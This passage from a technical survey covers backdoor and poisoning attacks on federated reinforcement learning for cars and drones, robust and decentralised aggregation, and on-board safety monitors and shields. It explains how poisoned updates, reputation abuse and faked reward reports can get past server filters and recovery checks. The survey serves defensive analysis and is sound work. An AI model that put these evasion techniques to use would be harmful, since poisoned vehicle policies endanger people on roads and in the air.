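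Gao and colleagues prove that the merged policy differs from the intended backdoor policy by at most 2LB, where L limits how quickly the action probabilities can change as the observation changes, and B limits the average size of an observation that contains the trigger. This guarantees very little, because two observations of size B are at most 2B apart, so the policy's responses to them can't differ by more than 2LB anyway. The bound is small only for a policy that behaves almost the same whatever it observes.

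The experiments in the video games Breakout and Seaquest are better evidence. In both games, the divided backdoor lowered scores about as much as an undivided one when the trigger was present. But Gao and colleagues didn't run any detector, so their claim that the parts are harder to detect is untested. The parts also might not combine the same way on most FRL servers, which merge parameters or gradients.

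### Two studies with labelled data

Two studies of vehicles and drones tested backdoors against more carefully chosen defences. Both used supervised learning, which relies on labelled data, so their results are only indirect evidence about federated reinforcement learning.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024), 40 simulated vehicles learn to predict a car's path, made up of 17 points, from a camera image. Four of the vehicles are malicious, and the server picks ten of the 40 at random in each of 30 rounds. In the Off-Track Attack, the malicious vehicles add a red square to 30 per cent of their images and bend the last five points of the correct path to the right.

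Without a defence, the average error was 3.19 on ordinary images and 3.52 on images with the trigger square, a gap of 0.33. Under FLTrust, the gap was 0.39. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's method, reduced the gap to 0.06, but Garg and colleagues found from individual predictions that the model still turned in response to the square. When they tested a photograph of a person beside a road holding up a screen showing the square, the model predicted a right turn, although the road went the other way.

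Their second attack, FLStealth, shows why a backdoor gets past checks that stop general damage. It trains a model to make the largest possible errors while keeping its parameters close to an honest model's. This raised the error under FLTrust from 3.04 to 484. Loss Defence, a simple check that discards the four models with the largest errors on the server's own test images, kept the error at 3.03. Against the Off-Track Attack, Loss Defence only narrowed the gap to 0.19, because a model with the backdoor predicts well on images without the square.

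Garg and colleagues add that an attacker needs to get past the defences in only one round for the trigger to reach every vehicle. At least one malicious vehicle takes part in about 70 per cent of rounds, or 21 of the 30. A defence with a 95 per cent chance of catching the attackers in each of those rounds would catch them in all 21 in only about a third of training runs. Later training by honest vehicles may weaken the backdoor, but the attacker can plant it again.

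*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence designed to detect the backdoor itself. Ten simulated drones train a shared detector of counterfeit GPS signals. Two malicious drones take some counterfeit examples, set one measurement to a value typical of real signals, and label them as real. They also triple the size of their updates and overstate their accuracy.

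The study measures backdoor lift, which is how much more often the compromised detector accepts counterfeit signals containing the trigger than an honestly trained detector does. The comparison is needed because the honestly trained detector already accepted 63.7 per cent of these signals. The lift was 24.2 percentage points under FedAvg and 30.4 under a rule that gives more weight to drones reporting higher accuracy. Overall accuracy fell by only about two points.

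The defence relies on a trusted set of examples at the server. For each of eight measurements, the server takes known counterfeit signals, sets that measurement to a typical real value, and runs every drone's model on the result. The server gives less weight to any model that accepts far more of these signals than the others, then takes the median of the weighted updates. In the main test, the defence reduced the lift to −2.7 points. It flagged both malicious drones in every round and an honest drone only once in 288 checks.

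The defence became unreliable when the drones had different mixes of data. It flagged the malicious drones in only 8 per cent of checks when counterfeit signals made up between 19 and 59 per cent of each drone's examples, and in none when the range was 12 to 72 per cent. The score divides each model's shortfall by the typical spread between models, so wider differences between honest drones' models made the malicious ones look normal. The median still held the lift to 6.5 and 10.0 points respectively, barely better than using the median alone.

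The main test also favoured the defence, because its probes used the same replacement value as the trigger. The detector was weak, with an accuracy of 71 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for labelling every signal real. All the data came from a single receiver.

### Searching a finished policy

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is further training on clean data. This helped in three contests but never restored the full win rate, and it made one result worse (last column of the BACKDOORL table). Another 500 passes over the data made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy can't unlearn its response to a trigger that rarely appears in normal contests. A fleet that keeps training on honest data faces the same problem.

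Gao and colleagues describe another defence, which keeps only the components of an observation that vary substantially in normal operation. This removes a trigger hidden in the other components, but a trigger based on how the car ahead brakes would remain, because braking is part of normal variation. The method could also erase a rare obstacle that the car needs to see.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for the trigger directly. It runs the policy in simulation and looks for a sequence of actions by another agent that leads to a low return, using as few runs as possible. Once it finds one, it plans the policy's actions during deployment to avoid the harm. For a car, this search would be useful even without a backdoor, because it would also find ordinary weaknesses. The method needs a simulator that can reproduce the trigger, and it could miss a backdoor that causes behaviour the reward doesn't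 penalise.

Filtering during training does not protect against someone who alters the policy afterwards. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) shows how to plant a backdoor by changing selected connections in a trained network, and proves that smaller changes are harder to detect from performance on normal inputs. An intruder on the server could plant a backdoor this way after the last merge.

None of the FRL experiments described here tested a backdoor that was both shaped to pass the filter and triggered by a natural traffic situation. Fang and colleagues did not test their voting method against backdoors either, although its certificate holds whether or not a trigger is present. But honest groups are more likely to disagree in rare situations, so the certificate is weakest where a natural trigger would be hardest to find.

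## Fleets without one trusted server

FedPG-BR, SecApp and the voting method all need a server that every member trusts, and many fleets have none. Drones over hostile ground can lose contact with their base, and rival companies may refuse to rely on a server that one of them runs. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* that a central server becomes a communication bottleneck. Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) object in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* that it is also a single point of failure. Agents can instead exchange updates directly and merge them on board, as the drones in AirFed do.

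### What agents lose without a server

A server compares updates from the whole fleet, but a drone in a large swarm may receive them only from its neighbours. Suppose an attacker controls four drones in a swarm of 100. A server that takes the median would limit their influence. But if all four fly close to a drone with only five neighbours, they supply four of the six updates it merges, counting its own. Robust aggregation rules can't protect that drone because they need an honest majority.

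A malicious agent can also equivocate by sending different updates to different agents. Suppose three honest agents compute the updates 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and each takes the median of these and the update it receives from the malicious agent. The malicious agent sends 0 to one of them, whose median becomes 0.8, and 2 to another, whose median becomes 1.2. These two agents then change their policies by different amounts. A server prevents this because it receives one update from each member and sends the same policy to all.

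If the policies drift far apart, merging them may no longer work, as McMahan and colleagues found when they averaged networks with different starting points. Some agents may also end up with much worse policies than others. In *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in image classifiers trained with BALANCE. In this method, proposed by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, each participant accepts only the neighbours' models it judges trustworthy. With ten participants, some of them malicious, and very uneven data, accuracy averaged 55 per cent but ranged from 35 to 69 per cent across participants.

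### How DecByzPG replaces the server

Jordan and colleagues' method, DecByzPG, makes every agent its own server and adds a procedure that keeps the policies together. Each round has five steps:

1. All agents make the same random choice between a large batch of N trajectories and a small batch of B.
2. Each agent runs its batch and computes an update. After a large batch, this is the average gradient.
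3. Each agent sends its update to all the others and merges the updates it receives with a robust rule.
4. Each agent moves its own policy in the direction of the merged update.
5. The agents exchange the resulting policies several times and bring them closer together.

The agents can make the common choice in step 1 without sending messages by running the same random-number generator from the same seed. If they chose separately, some honest updates would come from large batches and others from small ones, and the robust rule would have to compare estimates of different kinds. Large batches come up with probability only 1/N, so an agent runs at most B + 1 trajectories per round on average.

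After a small batch, the agent reuses what the fleet learned in the previous round:

v = (1/B) Σ [ g(τ | θₜ) − ω g(τ | θₜ₋₁) ] + (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)/η

The last term is the agent's previous policy change divided by the learning rate, which recovers the update that produced the change. The sum estimates how much the gradient has changed since then, using the same importance weights ω as FedPG-BR.

Step 5 is called averaging agreement. After κ exchanges, it guarantees that

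- the largest distance between two policies is at most 1/2^κ of what it was before;
- the average policy has moved by at most a constant times that earlier distance.

Ten exchanges would bring policies that start 0.4 apart to within 0.0004 of one another. But malicious agents can still skew the average while the others converge, and they can skew it more if the policies start far apart. The robust merging in step 3 therefore has to keep the policies close before the agreement starts.

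### What the guarantee costs

The proof allows fewer than a quarter of the agents to be malicious, whereas the version with a server, also by Jordan and colleagues, allows fewer than half. Every agent must be able to send messages to every other agent in synchronised rounds, and attackers must not alter or delay messages between honest agents. All agents must learn in copies of the same environment. Under these conditions, nearly all honest agents end up close to a stationary point. The guarantee excludes a share of the fleet slightly larger than the malicious share, so a few honest agents may not.

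Let ε be the length of the gradient that the fleet is willing to accept, α the malicious share and n the number of agents. Each agent then needs a number of trajectories of the order

α^(3/2)/ε⁴ + α^(1/2)/(nε⁴) + α^(1/2)/(n^(1/2)ε³) + 1/(nε³)

The bound for the version with a server has only the last two terms, and the bound for a lone agent is 1/ε³. For 13 agents, three of them malicious, and an ε of 0.1, the formulas give a data requirement of 0.21 times a lone agent's with a server and 1.7 times without one, ignoring constants. By the bound without a server, an agent that needs high accuracy would do better to learn alone.

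Jordan and colleagues trained 13 agents, three of them malicious, to balance a pole and to land a spacecraft, and repeated each test ten times. The malicious agents took random actions, sent strong noise, or chose updates that cancelled the honest ones. DecByzPG learned almost as fast as an honest fleet under all three attacks, and faster than a lone agent. Plain averaging without agreement failed on both tasks under the noise and cancelling attacks, and random actions also defeated it on the landing task.

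Unlike MinMax and the Normalized attack, none of these attacks was designed to evade a filter. As described, none involved equivocation either, so the tests provide little evidence about the danger the agreement step is meant to remove.

BR-DeFedRL, another decentralised method from 2024, has agents adjust how much weight they give to one another's messages. Weighting can reduce a malicious neighbour's influence, but it can't by itself ensure that the neighbour sends two agents the same message.

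### Consensus on one set of updates

Honest agents can keep their models from diverging at all if they agree on which updates to merge. Li, Bhujel and colleagues' DFL-C does this for image classifiers. Participants forward every update they receive to one another, and accept an update only when enough of them have confirmed the same version. They then vote on which accepted updates to use, and all merge those updates with the same formula.

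The method requires n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the total number of participants and f is the number of malicious ones. With ten participants, three of them malicious, an update needs seven confirmations. Any two groups of seven out of ten share at least four members, at least one of whom is honest. For both versions of an equivocator's update to be accepted, that honest participant would have to confirm both, which the rules forbid. With nine participants, the groups would have six members and might share only the three malicious ones, who could confirm both versions.

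Li and colleagues prove that all honest participants finish each round with the same model, even if messages arrive with unpredictable delays. But the group can't wait for everyone, since a silent participant may be malicious. With n participants, of whom up to f may be malicious, the group proceeds with as few as n − f updates, and the missing updates may all come from honest participants. In a group of ten, three malicious members could supply three of the seven updates, or 43 per cent.

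In the test with uneven data, every honest participant under DFL-C reached 68 per cent accuracy, about the same as the best participant under BALANCE. DFL-C has not been tested on reinforcement learning, where honest updates are noisier.

### Why the best policy can be out of reach

Agents can all agree on a wrong answer. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, study agents that share an environment, receive different rewards, and try to learn how well a policy serves the honest members on average. If just one member may be malicious, no method can guarantee the right answer, even when every agent can talk to every other.

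For example, suppose four drones report how much better the left route is for them than the right one, and their values are −1, −1, +1 and +4. If the fourth drone is lying, the honest drones' average is −1/3 and the team should go right. If the third is lying, the honest drones' average is +2/3 and the team should go left. The reports are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can always choose correctly. More data doesn't help, because a malicious drone can behave exactly like an honest one with unusual rewards.

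Hairi and colleagues also prove a limit on how many honest agents' rewards are guaranteed to influence the result. With seven honest drones and three malicious ones, no method can guarantee this for more than four of the honest drones. The three whose rewards are left out may be those with the most unusual experience.

These theorems concern multi-agent reinforcement learning, but the argument in the example also applies to FRL when agents' environments differ, even with a trusted server. If one car reports that gentle braking works best on its roads, the car's updates don't show the server whether the car drives on ice or is lying. Jordan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming identical environments, in which all honest agents have the same best policy.

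### When attackers control only the links

Two papers from 2026 recover exact results by assuming that every agent is honest and that attackers can corrupt only the messages between agents. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) proposes that agents also relay their neighbours' messages, so that each value arrives by several routes. If attackers corrupt up to F links in each of the two exchanges, they can mislead up to 2F agents in the first, which then relay the false value, and add F more false copies in the second. An agent therefore accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies.

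Two agents that rely on each other's values need at least 6F + 1 routes between them, each direct or through one other agent, so that enough true copies arrive. All other pairs must have no such routes. Lee and Panagou prove that, under this condition, every agent's table of values converges to the optimal one.

In a simulation of the method, ten robots learned which pair to send to each of six tasks, with one link corrupted in each exchange. The method found the best pair for all six tasks, while an earlier method that discards extreme values chose the wrong pair for four. But the robots' network had 42 of the 45 possible links, and drones spread over a wide area could not maintain that many.

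The September follow-up, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), replaces the table with learned policies. Like the first method, it allows the network to change over time. If attackers corrupt only one link across both exchanges, three routes and two identical copies are enough. Lee and Panagou prove that training converges to the same result as it would without an attack if agents estimate values and rewards with linear formulas. They also tested the method on robots that learn to move in formation.

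Neither method protects against a captured drone, although both titles include the words "fully Byzantine-resilient". If the drone sends the same false value to everyone, all the copies match. Digital signatures would also expose altered messages and would need far fewer links, but they can't stop an attacker from blocking messages.

Checking messages also doesn't protect against a drone that reports correctly but acts badly. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026), compromised members of a team secretly replace their planned actions with other ones. The learner sees the plan and the result, but not what each member did. Sun and Wang prove that the learner can't always tell from these records how much damage the attackers could do, because the attackers may hold back while the team is learning. This matters most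 for drones that fly together, since one drone's actions then directly affect the others.

### Regional servers

Some designs divide the fleet into regions, each with its own server. *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (Shit and Subudhi, 2025) describes HF-GAT, a system that groups drones into clusters of 20 to 50. Each drone avoids nearby drones by itself, a regional server merges the cluster's updates, and a third layer handles decisions for the whole swarm. An attacker who took over one regional server would endanger one cluster rather than the whole fleet, but the drones in that cluster still have to trust their server.

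In Shit and Subudhi's design, the regional server merges updates by trimmed mean as soon as it has 2f + 1 of them, where f is the assumed number of malicious drones. They assume that fewer than a third of the drones are malicious, so in a cluster of 31, f is ten and the server needs only 21 updates. If the malicious drones send theirs quickly, they can supply ten of the 21. Removing ten values at each end leaves only the median. But elsewhere the paper says that the server removes the top and bottom 20 per cent, or four values at each end, which would leave up to six extreme malicious values in the average. The published procedure also doesn't check whether a drone has already contributed, so one fast drone might supply several of the 21 updates.

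HF-GAT's privacy protection creates another weakness. Drones add random noise to their updates, and they add more when the system detects a greater threat. The extra noise widens the spread of honest updates just when the server most needs to recognise malicious ones. Rejected updates raise the threat score, so an attacker could trigger the extra noise by sending a few bad updates.

In simulation, HF-GAT kept the collision rate below 2 per cent with 500 drones. Under attack, the rate stayed below 6 per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for FedAvg. If the rate is the share of drones that collide, 6 per cent would be 30 drones in a fleet of 500. The results are only indirect evidence about FRL, because HF-GAT trains a network to estimate collision risk and the paper specifies no reward for the drones to maximise. Reinforcement learning appears only in a system used for comparison.

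*Byzantine-resilient UAV swarm federated reinforcement learning for low-altitude economy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines FRL with merging in layers, and reports strong resilience in a simulated task where drones round up a target.

### Reputation scores and ledgers

If agents can't judge an update on its own, they can consider the sender's past behaviour. DFL-C gives each participant a trust score that rises when its updates are close to those of other participants and change little from round to round. Participants caught equivocating get a score of zero for some time.

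Both signs of trustworthiness can mislead. Attacks such as MinMax are designed to stay close to honest updates, and PoisonedFL keeps malicious updates consistent across rounds. In FRL, an honest agent with a small batch might well score worse than such an attacker because its updates vary by chance. Li and colleagues tested equivocation, false labels and a simple backdoor, but left attacks that adapt to the score for future work.

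An attacker can also earn trust before abusing it. In DFL-C's tests, each new score included 80 per cent of the old one. A participant that turned malicious after behaving well would keep at least 80 per cent of its score in its first bad round and at least 51 per cent in its third. That could be enough for an attack just before the fleet releases a policy.

Shared ledgers such as blockchains keep a record that no single member can change. A ledger can show who sent an update, when they sent it, and that nobody has altered it since. If all agents merge only what the ledger contains, it also prevents equivocation. But it doesn't show that an update is good, since a poisoned update can be signed and recorded like any other. Against poisoning, a ledger is mainly useful afterwards, when investigators can use it to trace a bad policy to its sources and retrain without them.

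HF-GAT's log also stores zero-knowledge proofs that a drone's actions complied with a rule. Such a proof could show that a drone kept its distance, but not that its update will make other drones safer. Shit and Subudhi estimate that their log costs 85 per cent less than a blockchain and note that blockchains can take over half a second to reach agreement. That delay is too long for avoiding a collision, but hardly matters for policy updates that drones exchange every few minutes.

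### What a drone can afford

Training without a server takes many more messages. Suppose 13 drones use DecByzPG to train a policy the size of the one in Liang and colleagues' model cars, about 0.33 megabytes. With one exchange of updates and ten of policies, each drone sends 132 messages per round, or about 43 megabytes, compared with a single message if there were a server. On a shared radio channel that carries 10 megabits per second, a round would take about seven and a half minutes. If every transmission reached all the other drones at once, a round would take less than 40 seconds, and a compromised drone would find it harder to send conflicting messages to different drones.

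In *SketchGuard*, participants send compressed summaries of their models to all neighbours, then fetch full models only from the neighbours they accept. This saves data only when they reject a neighbour. In an honest fleet where everyone accepts everyone, the summaries would slightly increase the traffic.

A fleet with fewer communication links sends fewer messages but learns more slowly. In *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*, Li, Cao and Song report that the slow early phase of existing robust methods grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − λ), where 1 − λ measures how quickly information spreads through the network. Halving 1 − λ could therefore make this phase 64 times as long.

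Computing power is another limit. In Li, Bhujel and colleagues' tests with 4 to 13 participants, reaching consensus took tens of milliseconds for a small network similar in size to the model cars' policy, and up to tens of seconds for large image classifiers. One round of training on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer small enough for a drone, took one to four hours, longer than most small drones can fly on one battery. A smaller policy would train faster, but each drone would also have to run trajectories or collect them in flight.

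A swarm with a single owner can avoid most of these drawbacks by merging policies on the ground between flights, where it has good links and can use a server. Decentralised training makes more sense for drones that must learn during long missions out of contact, or for owners who can't agree on who should run the server.

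## On-board checks and recovery

None of the filters and votes described so far is certain to keep a harmful policy out of the vehicles, so a second line of defence is designed for policies that get through. A separate on-board program can override dangerous actions without having to identify whether an attack, a fault or poor training caused them. The fleet's operator can also release policies cautiously, withdraw a bad one and try to remove a malicious agent's contribution to it.

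### A learned driver with a simple backup

The best-known design for such a program is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and applied it to a machine that makes semiconductors. A fleet that downloads a newly merged policy every few minutes has much the same problem. The design has three parts:

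- a high-performance controller, here the learned policy, which normally drives but comes with no guarantee;
- a safe controller, which may do nothing except brake and is simple enough for engineers to verify;
- a monitor, which hands control to the safe controller before the vehicle gets into a state from which braking could no longer save it.

Verifying the learned policy would be better, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as not yet feasible. In FRL, the policy also changes with every merge, while the monitor and the safe controller stay the same. Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, also note that a verified fallback lets the main controller keep learning. Their proof rules out collisions if the vehicle and the obstacles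 move within assumed limits. In demanding simulations, they report significantly fewer collisions, which is a weaker result than the proof. They also ran the system on a one-fifth-scale vehicle.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a real rover whose policy had learned to drive along corridors by reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy runs in a virtual machine with internet access. The safety software runs on the same circuit board in an isolated virtual machine, which has no internet access and is the only one that can command the motors. The monitor uses laser distance measurements and not the camera. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a person allows it to continue.

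The rover stopped in time when it drove towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the policy's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 metre per second to 2. The rover weaved more but finished the course, because the monitor slowed it near the walls. That single run is little evidence of how well the monitor protects the rover's sides. Nesti and colleagues had made the side zones small to avoid needless stops, relying on the policy's limit of 1 metre per second, which the attack removed.

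### When the fallback must brake

A monitor for a car needs to know how much road the car requires to stop:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. Suppose a car drives at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary vehicle. The delay is half a second and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which GlobalAutoRegs gives as the minimum that UN rules require of the service brakes on buses and trucks. The car then needs

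25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 5) = 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 metres

With a margin of 5 metres, braking must start at a gap of 80 metres. The monitor has to act slightly earlier because it checks the gap only ten times a second, and a harmful policy could accelerate the car between checks. Accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover 2.5 metres before the next check and reach 25.3 metres per second. It would then need 76.7 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over at any check where the gap is below 2.5 + 76.7 + 5 = 84.2 metres. At larger gaps, the monitor can leave the policy in control until the next check, whatever action the policy takes.

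The result depends on the assumed deceleration. Suppose the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared. If the fallback takes over at 84.2 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 16 metres per second. On that road, the fallback should take over at 148 metres.

The calculation also limits how fast the car may drive. If its sensors reliably detect obstacles only within 50 metres, the car must not exceed about 18 metres per second (65 kilometres per hour).

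When the vehicle ahead is moving, the monitor can subtract that vehicle's stopping distance. The car in the first section drove 32.5 metres behind a leader at 25 metres per second. If the leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower at only 5, the follower needs a gap of 75 − 39 = 36 metres, even without a margin. A monitor that enforced this gap would interrupt ordinary driving. A calculation based on equal braking would reduce the required gap to 12.5 metres, but the monitor might then act too late in an emergency.

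### Shields that change single actions

A shield intervenes less drastically than the Simplex monitor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The shield removes unsafe options if the policy chooses from a list, and it can substitute a nearby safe value if the action is a number. In the example above, a car with a gap of 83 metres can safely hold its speed until the next check but can't safely accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. A shield would block only the acceleration, while the Simplex monitor would already be braking.

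*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of every action in every situation, then builds a shield that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1 or 0.1 per cent. In a small grid world with lava, shielded agents broke the safety rule only a few times during training. An unshielded agent learned to score reasonably well but kept falling into the lava.

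Drones and cars face too many situations for such a list, so their shields often use a formula called a control barrier function. It gives a number h that is positive while the vehicle is safe, and the shield requires that

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

With γ = 0.2, the safety margin can shrink by at most a fifth per step, so a vehicle must approach an obstacle more slowly as it gets closer.

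Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, added a related filter to a drone that steers by a depth camera. The filter changes the commanded acceleration as little as it can while keeping the drone clear of the nearest obstacle point. The table shows the percentage of successful flights through eight unfamiliar simulated courses, with 50 attempts on each:

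| Target speed | Policy alone | Policy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5 | 88.75 |
| 5 m/s | 94.0 | 100 |
| 7 m/s | 52.25 | 75.0 |
| 9 m/s | 37.25 | 47.5 |

The filter intervened in 13 per cent of control steps in complex simulations and never took longer than 0.4 milliseconds. Even with the filter, more than half the flights at 9 metres per second failed. On a real indoor course, the drone flew at 7 metres per second and succeeded in nine and eight of ten flights in the two most cluttered of four layouts.

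A shield also affects what a fleet learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training on the action the vehicle carried out. Otherwise, when the shield replaces an action, training attributes the replacement's result to the action the policy proposed.

Some researchers try to train the policy to follow the filter's safety limits so that the drone can fly without a filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports that in real flights, two drones met in a narrow opening and touched because the policy steered them together. In a federated fleet, a poisoned update could also erase safe behavior that exists only in the policy's parameters. A separate filter avoids this risk, provided that federated updates can't change it.

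### What on-board checks miss

The braking calculation can't help if the car doesn't detect the obstacle. Zhang, Lei and colleagues' drone succeeded in only 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles, and most of the failures happened because obstacles approached from its blind spots. Some experiments don't test perception. In the quadrotor flights of *Policy Library CBF* (2026), the 10 or 12 moving obstacles were virtual, and the computer gave the safety filter their positions and velocities.

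A shield that works as designed can still be ineffective because of false positives, where it blocks safe actions. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated delivery drones that were supposed to stay at least 100 metres apart while an attacker falsified their satellite positions by up to 60 metres. The shield brought no measurable improvement, even though it allowed for the possible position error. It looked only one step ahead and interfered with manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many steps.

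The method that worked was to show the policy each neighbour as close as the possible position error allowed. This cut the number of times drones came within 100 metres of one another from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated run, averaged over all levels of falsification. When the positions were accurate, it raised the number from 0.02 to 0.08. The method relies on the policy to react sensibly to danger, which a poisoned policy may not do. Zongo and Wei note that blocking a policy's actions can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, so a fleet at risk of both falsified positions and poisoning may need both methods.

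Guarantees also hold only under their assumptions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) assumes that obstacles stand still and sensors work. Under those conditions, its safety layer prevented a collision in all ten simulated runs in which the learned system missed an obstacle in its lane, while the learned system alone crashed in all ten.

Their other experiment measured needless stopping. With a harmless obstacle in the next lane, the car finished only one run in ten with an older version of the safety layer, which braked for anything nearby, and seven in ten with the new version. The new version uses the learned system's estimate of the lane markings to decide whether an obstacle is in the way, and if the obstacle is in the next lane, it releases the accelerator instead of braking. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is safe if faults can't spread between lane detection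 and obstacle detection. In their simulation, however, one network does both. An attacker who poisoned that network could hide an obstacle and shift the lane markings at once, so the safety layer would treat an obstacle straight ahead as harmless.

Needless stopping can also be dangerous, since a car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. An attacker could cause such stops across the fleet by training a policy to come just close enough to obstacles to trigger the fallback. A better fallback would steer the car to a safe place. Moller, Tungka and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, ran a simple trajectory planner with predictable timing on an automotive-grade computer, but they describe this as a first step towards an emergency planner.

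Collision checks also miss other kinds of harm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they rarely test whether a command will keep a vehicle out of restricted areas or let it finish its mission. A poisoned policy could make a drone avoid every obstacle but fly until its battery ran out.

### Random faults in a fleet of drones

The main study of recovery in FRL drone navigation, *FRL-FI*, concerns hardware faults. Wan and colleagues simulated random bit flips, in which a stored or transmitted 0 becomes a 1 or vice versa. They first tested 12 agents, each in its own maze of 10 by 10 cells. Each agent sees only the four neighbouring cells and must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They then tested four simulated drones that steer by camera, measuring how far each flew before crashing. Each maze test was repeated 1,000 times and each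 drone test 100 times.

A server fault in their study corrupts the policy that agents receive, and an agent fault corrupts what the server receives. They found that:

- server faults did more damage, because the corrupted policy reaches everyone, while averaging dilutes one agent's error;
- larger fleets of drones withstood faults better, and a fleet with a server fault still did better than a faulty drone learning alone;
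- faults late in training did more damage than early ones, although the maze agents recovered if they trained for longer;
- flips from 0 to 1 did more damage than the reverse, because most parameters are small and such a flip can make one very large.

The drone's number format also affects how much damage a bit flip can do. One flip can change a parameter by 512 when the whole-number part has ten bits, but can add at most 8 when it has four, and the format with four bits for that part proved more robust. Merging less often reduced the damage from server faults but increased the damage from agent faults, since a faulty drone had to wait longer for a good policy.

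Wan and colleagues propose one defence for training and one for the finished policy. During training, the system raises an alarm if an agent's reward drops by more than 25 per cent for 50 episodes in a row in the mazes, or 200 for the drones. If only one agent's reward has dropped, that agent gets a fresh copy of the policy from the server's last checkpoint, which the server saves every five merges. If more than half the agents are affected, the server also returns to the checkpoint. With this defence, the maze agents reached their goals in over 96 per cent of attempts and the drones flew more than 712 metres, both close to normal. If agents merge after every episode, the server will have replaced its checkpoint ten times before a 50-episode alarm, so it should also keep older ones.

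After training, the system records the lowest and highest parameter values in each layer of the policy network and widens that range by 10 per cent. If a parameter later falls outside the range, the network skips the calculations that use that parameter. Under faults, this raised the maze agents' success rate by up to 3.3 times and the drones' flight distance by 1.4 times.

The two defences added less than 2.7 per cent to the running time. The usual alternative, three copies of the computing hardware, would add weight and use more power. Wan and colleagues estimate the extra hardware would shorten safe flights by 9.3 per cent for one type of drone and 87.8 per cent for the small DJI Spark.

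### Why an attacker is harder to catch

These defences look for the large, aimless errors that random faults tend to cause, which an attacker can avoid making. The reward alarm relies on rewards that the agents report, so a malicious agent can report normal ones. Honest agents would still notice a policy that drives badly everywhere, but not a hidden backdoor. Attackers who controlled more than half the agents could also report false drops in reward and force the server to discard good policies.

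The range check is just as easy to pass. If a layer's parameters lie between −0.8 and 0.9, the check accepts anything from −0.88 to 0.99. An attacker who changes a parameter from 0.5 to −0.5 may reverse its effect without setting off the check. If the poisoning happened during training, the recorded range already includes the attacker's changes.

The reassuring findings about agent faults don't apply to attacks either. A larger fleet dilutes a random error and longer training repairs a single fault, but an attacker can send larger updates and repeat them in every round. In an earlier test by Anwar and Raychowdhury, who also worked on *FRL-FI*, one malicious drone out of four made the others crash almost immediately. Checkpoints are still useful for recovering from an attack, but the operator needs other ways to detect one.

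### Releasing and withdrawing a policy

An operator can limit the damage by giving a new policy to a few vehicles first. Suppose a poisoned policy causes one crash in 10,000 trips. A hundred cars that each make two trips a day complete 1,400 trips in a week, so the operator has a 13 per cent chance of seeing a crash in that time. With a thousand cars, the chance is 75 per cent. Monitors and shields can provide an earlier warning, because they should intervene far more often than cars crash. If interventions rise sharply after a release, the operator can stop the rollout before anyone is hurt.

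The test vehicles should take no part in training, so that a malicious agent from training can't help evaluate the policy. Some of them should keep the old policy and drive in the same places during the same week as the others. Otherwise the operator can't tell whether a rise in interventions comes from the new policy or from conditions such as snow. Even a careful trial will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

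Staged release conflicts with learning on the road because the basic training cycle needs fresh trajectories from the latest policy in every round. If each version needed a week of trials first, the 2,000 rounds of the highway simulation would take 38 years. A fleet could do most of its training in simulation and release new versions only occasionally, or use methods that can learn from trajectories from older policies.

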